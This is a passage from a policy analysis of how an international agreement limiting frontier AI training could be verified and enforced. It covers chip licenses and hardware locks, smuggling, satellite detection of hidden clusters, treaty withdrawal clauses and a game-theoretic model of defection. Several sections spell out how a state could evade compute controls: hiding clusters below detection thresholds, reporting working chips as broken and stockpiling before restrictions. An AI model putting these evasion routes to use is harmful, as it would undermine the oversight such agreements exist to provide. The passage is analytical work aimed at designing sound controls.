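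Growth may well slow before then. The capacity added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Slower growth would leave fewer unlocked chips at the start, but their share of all chips would fall more slowly. A firmware lock like Petrie's would shorten the wait and could lock some chips already sold, if their owners installed it.

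### Chips from a state's own factories

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism could stop a state with an independent chip industry from going back to unlocked chips. China is building such an industry. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Nvidia will produce. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter.

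Even Huawei's modest output depends partly on foreign parts. Most powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascends will use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the total will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, when it would be about 1 million H100-equivalents a year.

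SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Export controls on chipmaking machines will probably preserve that gap until at least 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Huawei could still produce AI chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030.

Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, but on paper the Ascend chips it makes in 2026 could match Grok 4's training compute in 17 days. In practice they would need longer, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

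The United States would also struggle to supply itself. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan, and two of the three leading HBM manufacturers are South Korean. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) regards this concentration as an asset that governments should protect. He recommends that they let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept verification later.

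Export controls may strengthen a rival's chip industry in the long run. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls have this effect. Compulsory locks on American chips could do the same, because buyers who suspect a backdoor have a reason to choose Chinese chips without locks. An agreement that covered only exported chips would therefore encourage the production of chips that it could not control.

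### Hidden and missing chips

A state that expects restrictions has a reason to stock up beforehand. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024. That was enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Barnett warns that governments could also stockpile AI chips before an agreement, and may refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military datacenters.

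Smugglers already move chips in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says its figures for diverted chips are almost certainly too low because they cover only six months of government records.

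Trade statistics and inspections can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so are not necessarily in China.

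Under an agreement, a state could also report working chips as broken. If it owned 5 million and falsely said that 2 percent had failed in a year, it could hide 100,000. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. This precaution matters most for unlocked chips, which need no license renewals.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well such controls hold up as the compute needed for a breach falls. They call the compute level at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Inspectors can check a small monitored cluster as thoroughly as a large one and can cut its power in an emergency. Hidden clusters get harder to find as they shrink, so searching for them is the first control to fail.

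| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Approximate power | What might give it away from above | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 40 years |
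| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months | 400 years |

The times assume the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed. The first threshold, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is the upper training limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A cluster far too small for a frontier training run could exceed that limit within weeks or months.

The evidence that satellites can find clusters of 10,000 chips comes from one program that recognizes datacenters in images. It found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Nobody had tried to hide these buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state did try, observers could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

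Sales records provide a separate check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which is an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is loose, because a million H100s could match Grok 4's training compute in 15 days.

Satellites can detect a datacenter's cooling equipment, and the amount of cooling it needs depends on its power use, so inefficient chips are easier to find. Huawei's datacenter in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. H100s would need roughly half as much power for the same computing capacity. Newer Nvidia chips are harder to find because they are more efficient. Nvidia claims that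 its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous one.

### When a breach needs less compute

The times in the table will shrink as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Starting today, 10,000 hidden H100s would need four years to train a model as capable as Grok 4. If they started two years from now, they would need about five months at the lowest estimated rate. At the highest rate, 100 H100s starting then could do it in six weeks. The range is too wide to tell how long a limit on compute would remain useful, but even at the lowest rate, a fixed search threshold would be outdated within a few years.

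If the most powerful models could be trained over ordinary internet connections, a state could break a limit without any site large enough to attract attention. Aarne and Petrie doubt that training such models across huge numbers of home computers will ever be feasible. Barnett worries more about networks of small datacenters. Governments could respond by setting stricter limits on unmonitored clusters, watching internet traffic more closely and doing more intelligence work, but each step would make an agreement more intrusive or expensive.

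Chip locks would help least once a dangerous model exists. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few. The control system would then have to cover even very small clusters of unlocked chips. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

Barnett therefore proposes limits on research that makes training cheaper or easier to spread out. Such limits would be hard to verify, and much harder if AI systems could do the research themselves. He considers losing track of existing chips difficult to reverse, and progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, he wants governments to start tracking chips before deciding whether they want an agreement.

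### Reducing the unlocked stock

Governments can find most existing chips with ordinary records. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales data, followed by random inspections to confirm that each registered chip is still with its owner and not part of an unregistered cluster. This is manageable because ownership is concentrated. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, researchers using satellite images, permits and other public sources had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). But a census could not rule out a secret government datacenter, especially if a government ordered companies to falsify their records.

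Once inspectors know where the chips are, owners could return some of them to have locks fitted. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead gather all but the smallest clusters at declared sites. Barnett suggests that governments could take a milder step now by limiting direct sales to small buyers and letting them rent computing power from large datacenters. This would keep the chips in fewer places without denying anyone access to them.

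A buy-back could remove chips from owners who are too small to inspect regularly. In the largest American smuggling case, prosecutors described servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $18,000 each. Smaller or unidentified owners outside China held about 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Buying all of them at that price would cost around $60 billion, and older chips should be cheaper. But a government that wanted a secret reserve would not sell, so a buy-back would mainly shrink the supply available to smugglers and secret projects.

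New chips are easier to control than old ones. Aarne and Petrie's registry would include the most important chipmaking machines, and inspectors would visit factories at random to check what the production lines are making. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If inspectors could no longer track a factory's output, governments could halt production there as a last resort.

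If these measures removed nearly all unlocked chips, a state that openly broke the agreement would have to make new ones before it could train a large model. In its production model, Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Suppose China left an agreement in 2028 and began making 1 million H100-equivalents of unlocked chips a year, using only its own memory. The first would be ready after five months. If each chip were used for training as soon as it was finished, they would match Grok 4's training compute between eight and nine months after the breach. At the 2026 rate with Chinese HBM, about 120,000 a year, reaching that total would take 15 months. For the United States, the wait would depend on whether factories in Taiwan and South Korea kept supplying it.

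With inspection alone, either state could start the forbidden run on its existing chips the same day. Locks would therefore give the other side most of a year to respond, if the locks held that long. The delay would be shorter if the lock were a sealed enclosure or network card that workers add at the end of production, because the factory might already have ordinary chips waiting for it. A state with 500,000 old chips in a secret datacenter could finish the run in a month, before its factories delivered any new chips.

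## False triggers, outdated rules and the right to leave

At 4:30 in the morning on December 6, 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data network because a security certificate had expired. Such a certificate is a signed file that marks a key or a piece of software as trusted until a fixed date, much as a chip license does for a chip. The British communications regulator Ofcom investigated and reported in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers. The faulty software came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) reported disturbances that day in several countries, on networks that used the same two versions of the software.

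Nobody had attacked O2 or accused it of anything. Its incident team started work within 20 minutes, but O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a fix. O2 had tested the software before accepting it, but Ericsson had built the certificate into the program without telling O2, and the tests were not designed to find such an error. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps, so even a careful operator can lose a whole network to an expiry date it doesn't know about.

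AI chips with expiring licenses could suffer a false trigger of the same kind, a shutdown that takes effect although nobody broke the agreement.

### Time to repair and time to cheat

Suppose each renewal of a datacenter's licenses has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, because of a software fault, a lost connection or an official who doesn't turn up. If the failures are independent, the chance that all n renewals succeed is 0.999<sup>n</sup>. Over five years, the chance of at least one failure is 84 percent with daily renewal and about 6 percent with monthly renewal. But a longer license also gives more computing time to a violator who starts a forbidden run just after a renewal. The last column of the table assumes 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed.

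| License length | Renewals in five years | Chance of at least one failure | Computation possible on the last license (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3,650 | 97% | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 day | 1,825 | 84% | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 week | 260 | 23% | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 month | 60 | 6% | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 months | 20 | 2% | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

A failed renewal need not stop the chips if the owner renews early. With a one-week license that the issuer replaces every day, engineers have six days to repair a fault before anything stops. A fault usually lasts until someone fixes it, so failures on consecutive days are not independent, and the chips' continued operation depends on the repair taking less than six days. O2's fault would have been repaired in time. Petrie also recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time for restoring communications.

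But a violator gets the same six days. A chip can't detect whether a license is missing because of a fault or because the issuer refused to sign it, so any reserve that protects honest owners also helps violators.

A grace period at reduced speed would be a better compromise. If chips kept running for three days at a tenth of their normal speed after their license expired, an honest owner could use that time to keep the most urgent services going. A violator with 100,000 H100s would gain about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, compared with 10<sup>25</sup> at full speed. The slowdown would also warn the operators, whereas O2's certificate gave no sign of trouble until it expired.

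Petrie suggests sending licenses by satellite or carrying them on a storage device if the network is down. With 10,000 security blocks per chip and a 64-byte signature per block, the licenses for 100,000 chips take up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Power cuts are harder to deal with, because Petrie's blocks reset their allowance to zero when they lose power. A chip with six days left on its license would need a new license as soon as the power returned. Licenses already in transit would be useless, since the blocks would have produced new random numbers. If a storm cut both the power and the network, a courier would have to take the new numbers to the issuer and bring back signatures before an undamaged datacenter could restart. Memory that kept the allowance through a power cut would solve this, but an owner could then switch chips off and save their allowance for a forbidden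 run.

Failures that affect chips one at a time are a nuisance at most. If 0.1 percent of 100,000 chips missed their renewal each day, the operator would lose 100 chips until the next attempt. A shared fault is more dangerous because it can stop every chip at once. O2's network failed because every copy of the software contained the same expiry date. An issuer could reduce this danger by having licenses expire on different days at different datacenters, so that a fault would show up in a few places first. But rivals who can shut down each other's chips are safer in a crisis if their licenses expire together, so both would have to follow the same staggered schedule.

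### A limit that loosens by itself

A lock can also work perfectly but enforce a rule that no longer makes sense. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The lowest estimate that Barnett cites is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a run at the limit in two years would produce a model that takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today. In less than six years, a run at the limit would match Grok 4, which took about 500 times that much compute to train. At the highest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 60, that would take 18 months. Both estimates are for a world without limits on AI. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which would probably slow the improvement, but they don't expect to stop it completely.

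To hold capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. At the lowest rate, the limit would fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in just over four years. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft exempts from monitoring, can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in less than three weeks, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor clusters that small.

Scher and colleagues propose that the agreement's technical body test models trained within the limits to learn how capable they have become. The body could then change the thresholds unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Scher and colleagues also propose a review conference every three years, but suggest that this may not be often enough. At the lowest rate, the same limit would allow the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years.

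If a rule is easy to change, companies and generals will press for looser limits, which is one reason Scher and colleagues require consensus for amendments. Each software update could also cause a false trigger. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly and people had to repair them by hand. Trying each update on a small share of chips first would catch most such errors. But it would also leave the remaining chips under the old rules for days or weeks, and a state might arrange for its own chips to be updated last.

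Governments could instead agree on a schedule in advance, for example that the limit falls to a third of its value every year unless all of them decide otherwise. A state that wants looser rules benefits from deadlock under a fixed limit, because training methods improve while the argument continues. If the limit were falling, delay would help the state that wants stricter rules. The schedule would still be a guess, because if methods improved tenfold each year, a limit that fell only to a third would keep getting looser in practice.

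### Iran and the snapback

The snapback in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the closest diplomatic equivalent of an expiring license. The negotiators expected that Russia or China might veto new United Nations sanctions if Iran cheated. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, the old sanctions would therefore return 30 days after a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to continue Iran's relief. The snapback was itself set to expire on October 18, 2025.

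The United States was the first to try to use the snapback. It had left the agreement in 2018, but in August 2020 it invoked the snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government acted on this.

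A chip can check whether a signature is valid, but not whether the signer still has the right to use its key. If an agreement on AI chips gave each member a key that could trigger a shutdown, a state that had left the agreement could still use its key unless someone had removed it from every chip. The members would need to agree beforehand on who could remove keys and when.

Britain, France and Germany invoked the snapback on August 28, 2025, two months after Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. They offered to postpone it by up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On September 19 a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received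 four votes, and the sanctions returned on September 28.

Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid. They argued that the three European governments had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments under it. On October 18 they declared that the resolution and all its restrictions had expired. The European Union had already restored its sanctions, so governments were acting on opposite views of which sanctions were in force. In November Iran ended a two-month-old arrangement for resuming international inspections.

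The snapback's expiry date put pressure on the Europeans to use it, because they would have lost the option if they had kept negotiating past October 18. A shutdown power over AI chips that ended on a fixed date would similarly tempt its holders to use it in the final weeks. Refusing a chip license is easier to reverse than the snapback, though, because lifting the restored sanctions would take another Council decision.

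### How states leave treaties

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, had no end date. Either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, but it had to explain those events and give six months' notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) uses nearly the same words but requires only three months. Both treaties let the departing state judge for itself whether the events are extraordinary enough.

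The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002, and two days later construction of silos for missile interceptors began in Alaska. Russia had six months to object but could not prevent the withdrawal.

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period was left. Many governments still don't accept this as a lawful withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

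*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 international agreements. Sixty percent had an exit clause, according to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The usual notice period was six or twelve months. If a treaty has no provision for leaving, international law presumes that states may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

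Governments do use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but these involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements in force or registered during those years. A departing state remains bound during the notice period, which is meant to discourage it from leaving and breaking the rules on the same day. North Korea's case shows that this offers little protection when a state declares the notice period over.

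An exit right looks like a serious weakness in an agreement on AI. A state that is gaining strength can stay until it is ready to win a race and then leave lawfully, so its rival has as much reason to fear the future as it would without the agreement. States can also use the threat of leaving to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, which deprived them of American funding, and rejoined after they changed their behavior. Scher and colleagues fear that one departure from an AI agreement would set off others. Their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues could not readily find such a duty in any earlier treaty.

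A government would hesitate to join an agreement if leaving meant giving up its AI industry. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the usual theory that exit clauses attract members by insuring them against a change in circumstances or the departure of others. A long notice period protects those who stay from sudden opportunism. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects. A government that had changed its mind would be more likely to cheat if it had no plausible way to leave.

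Locks on chips make this last argument stronger. If a state can never leave lawfully, it has a reason to start looking for a secret way around the lock on the day it signs. A more cautious agreement could begin with a fixed term, as the NPT did. The NPT entered into force in 1970 for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995, after they had seen how it worked.

### Four months' notice

Finke surveyed eight treaties and treaty systems on weapons and the environment and found that none specified the conditions under which their restrictions would become unnecessary. This matters for AI because most proposals treat a limit as temporary. Finke considers several tests, such as approval by a council of experts or a period without serious AI incidents, and finds that interested parties could manipulate them. Companies would try to satisfy the wording of a safety test, and someone who wanted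 to keep the limits could cause an incident.

The recommended agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A treaty can leave the choice between extending and ending to a conference, but the designers of a chip lock have to decide in advance whether it opens or stays shut if the conference reaches no decision.

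Members could also leave individually in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a datacenter. Members would then need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt datacenter is planned to take 12 months, but one frontier datacenter was built in about four. Among the 86 agreements with notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analyzed, four months is at the 28th percentile for length. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

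The calculation assumes that the members notice the building site on the first day. If they notice it two months late, they will still be waiting for two months after the outsider switches on its chips. A gigawatt can power about a million H100s, which could match Grok 4's training compute in 15 days.

A four-month notice period may also be too short to protect the members from each other. A departing state with 500,000 H100s needs no more hardware. It can write the software and collect the data during the notice period, start training on the first day after it ends, and match Grok 4 a month later. The other members would have five months between the announcement and the finished model.

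Japan used a notice period this way in the 1930s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. Its naval architects spent those years designing the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever built. The treaty restricted only ships, and nobody could have enforced a limit on design work. A shipyard laid the *Yamato*'s keel ten months after the limits ended.

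A longer notice period can outlast the government that gives notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement's terms kept the country in until November 4, 2020, the day after a presidential election, and the country rejoined under the next president 107 days later. When Trump gave notice again in 2025, near the start of a term, the one-year wait was too short to outlast his government.

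| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | State explains the extraordinary events |
| Finke | 4 months | Extraordinary events only; whole agreement ends or is up for extension after 5 years |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | State explains the extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year | No notice in the first 3 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 1 year | State gives up its large AI clusters and chipmaking machines |
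| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | One state's notice ends the treaty for all |

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), copies the ABM Treaty's terms, including the six months.

### An unlock that nobody can hurry

Under an ordinary treaty, a departing state waits out the notice period because it promised to. If locks on its chips enforce the agreement, the chips stay locked after the state announces its withdrawal, until someone unlocks them. If that requires rivals' signatures, the rivals can refuse to sign, or shut the chips down by not renewing the state's licenses. The state would then be unable to use its right to leave in practice.

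A delayed unlock opens the chips automatically a fixed time after their owner gives notice. A state can eventually leave the limit, but the lock holds it to the notice period, which nothing did in North Korea's case. If a capable government could break the locks in about a year, as analysts guessed about the warheads in Ukraine, letting it leave lawfully after 12 months may concede very little. A lawful exit also gives the government less reason to work on a bypass in secret.

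The rivals must learn of the notice when the countdown starts. If the owner's signature alone can start it, a state could quietly begin the countdown in a few datacenters, but if the rivals must countersign, they can block the exit by doing nothing. One solution is to require receipts from, say, three of five neutral witnesses, who promise to publish every notice they sign. No rival could then stop the countdown alone, and a state that wanted to hide it would have to corrupt three witnesses.

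A rolling commitment would avoid countersignatures. Each month, a state's chips would produce proof that their restrictions extend 12 months ahead. If one month's proof didn't arrive, the rivals would know that they had about 11 months before the restrictions expired. Petrie and colleagues' binding commitments, in which an owner restricts its chips for a fixed period, could work this way. But a state could report 50,000 chips as destroyed, hide them and wait a year for their restrictions to expire. To prevent this, missing chips would have to stop working when their restrictions expired, which would bring back operating licenses and the rivals' power to withhold them.

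The countdown also needs a clock that the owner cannot speed up. Aarne and Petrie assume that each device has a clock on board, but its designers would have to protect it from an owner with a strong interest in making it run fast. A possible substitute is a mathematical puzzle that takes a long series of steps to solve, each of which must be finished before the next can begin. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published one that he expected to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. Such a puzzle would go out of date just as a limit in FLOP does, and a state could start solving it in secret.

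If state A leaves the agreement and its chips unlock while state B's stay locked, B falls behind through no fault of its own. The agreement could unlock everyone's chips on the same day, as the Washington Naval Treaty released all its members together, but then one state's notice of withdrawal would end the agreement. A gentler rule would give the other members a month to decide whether to leave on the same date as A. No member would have to keep its chips locked after A's were unlocked, and the agreement could survive if A was a minor power.

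A government at war may not be willing to wait out a notice period. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a member that gives notice of withdrawal and is in an armed conflict when the period ends must keep its obligations until the conflict is over. Governments might accept such a rule for AI chips more easily if the locks restricted only large training runs. Their armed forces could then keep using the models they already had, and a new model would often come too late to affect the fighting.

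## How the devices compare with each other and with inspection alone

Inspectors could start work within months of an agreement, while most devices that would bind a state exist only as designs. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" methods have a working prototype or product, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear way to build them.

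Physical inspection can be deployed now. Hardware off-switches, including chip licenses that expire, still need R&D, and shared control of training runs is speculative. Remote disablement needs technical R&D, and its political prospects are speculative because many states would refuse to let others switch off their chips. The only means of enforcement that can be deployed now are export controls, reporting rules and the power of cloud companies to turn customers away, and none of these can stop a government from using chips it already owns.

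The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret research may be further along. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The rating for inspection may be too generous where a state works hard to deceive its inspectors. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers think that level is not yet feasible.

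The table compares inspection with the four devices. The readiness column follows Ansari except in the last row, because computing centers abroad are not among the 20 methods.

| Arrangement | What is still missing | Readiness | Time to deploy | How a violator escapes | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | Reliable ways to find small hidden sites | Deployable | Months | Hides a site, or continues openly | A false accusation, with time to check it |
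| Expiring chip licenses | A lock that withstands the owner's own laboratories | Requires R&D | Under a year in firmware; 5.5 to 8 years in hardware | Uses unlocked chips or breaks the lock | Chips stop, along with the services that run on them |
| Jointly signed training runs | A chip that recognizes a large run; a way to manage the keys | Speculative | At least as long as hardware licenses | Uses unlocked chips or splits the run | A delayed project, or ordinary work blocked by mistake |
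| Mutual shutdown powers | The same lock, with keys that rivals share | Lock requires R&D; politically speculative | As for licenses | Secretly unlocks its own chips, then shuts down its rival's | Retaliation that disables both sides' AI in a crisis |
| Centers under joint or foreign control | Protection of models and data against the host | Not rated | About a year to build; unknown for the protection | Keeps enough chips at home, or retakes the center by force | The host seizes the chips or steals a model |

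Inspection alone is closer to ready than the devices, and its errors would do less harm, but it is the only arrangement under which a violator can continue after others have noticed. Hidden or unlocked chips would let a state evade nearly all five devices. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include licenses enforced by firmware.

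Hardware locks may also arrive too late. Governments can require locks on most new chips only while a few companies make nearly all chips. Ansari expects this concentration to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, even the fastest hardware-lock program would barely finish in time if it began in January 2027.

### More hopeful estimates

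Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of FlexHEGs as "medium" and estimate that they would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They also expect limits on the connections between groups of chips could be ready within a year. Ansari rates such limits as speculative if they are part of the chip and near-term if they are part of the equipment around it. The estimates differ partly because Scher and Thiergart count only research and development, while Ansari adds the years it takes to replace old chips.

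Scher and Thiergart also argue that access can often replace technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code running on a cluster doesn't need a chip that can recognize a training run, and if nobody has built a chip with an off-switch, someone can unplug the datacenter. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as the reliable last resort, because an operator can do it for a whole facility from a single point and inspectors can check that it stays off. But a power switch binds a state only if somebody else can use it, because the host government can order its own staff to turn the power back on.

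*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) makes the strongest claim for inspection. It proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would question employees, examine hardware, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. They could use AI systems to search this material for possible violations.

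Such inspectors could check compliance with rules that no chip can enforce. For example, an agreement might limit how long AI agents may do AI research without supervision, or which skills developers may improve after a model's initial training. By reading the code and the data, an inspector can often tell whether a training exercise teaches medical diagnosis or hacking, which no one could determine from a chip's count of operations.

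Inspectors could learn the companies' secrets, but Choussat and Khoja argue that full access would change less than it seems because spies, hackers and departing employees already carry those secrets to rivals. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Counting warheads is easier than judging research, however, and inspectors at AI companies could watch a forbidden run but not stop it. They would also miss any project outside the companies they visit, so the proposal still depends on an accurate count of chips.

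Scher and colleagues likewise believe their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, although advances in AI could weaken it. If inspection is good enough to start with, the case for binding devices depends on whether they would make an agreement harder to break.

### When breaking an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie analyze this with a simple model of two rival states. Each can keep an agreement on AI or secretly break it. Once a state discovers the other's breach, it drops its own restrictions and the two race. The model uses these values:

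- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, winning is worth twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that defects first wins the race, provided that no catastrophe ends it.

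A defector gains only if the race avoids a catastrophe and it then wins. The expected value of defecting is therefore U(W) multiplied by the probabilities of these two events. Keeping the agreement is better if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 1/1.8, or 0.56. Two equal rivals each have a 0.5 chance of winning an open race, so in the second case even a small head start makes defection worthwhile.

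| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit on P(W\|D) if P(doom) is 0.1 | If P(doom) is 0.2 | If P(doom) is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.83 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In the cell marked "no limit", even a defector who is sure to win would do better to keep the agreement. When P(W|D) is 1, the condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) must exceed 1 − 1/U(W). This threshold is one third if winning is worth 1.5, and one half if it is worth 2.

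Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print this threshold as 1/U(W). That formula gives the correct threshold when U(W) is 2, but one that is too low when winning is worth more. If winning is worth 10, the printed formula implies that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to deter a state that is certain to win. At that risk, defecting would still be worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the risk would have to exceed 90 percent to deter the state. Their numerical examples use the correct condition.

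The result depends heavily on U(W), the value a state places on winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. U(W) would be near 1 for a state that cared only about keeping its present position, and between 2 and 10 for one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, an even chance of winning is worth more than the agreement once U(W) exceeds about 2.2. Neither side would then want the agreement, however quickly inspectors could report a breach.

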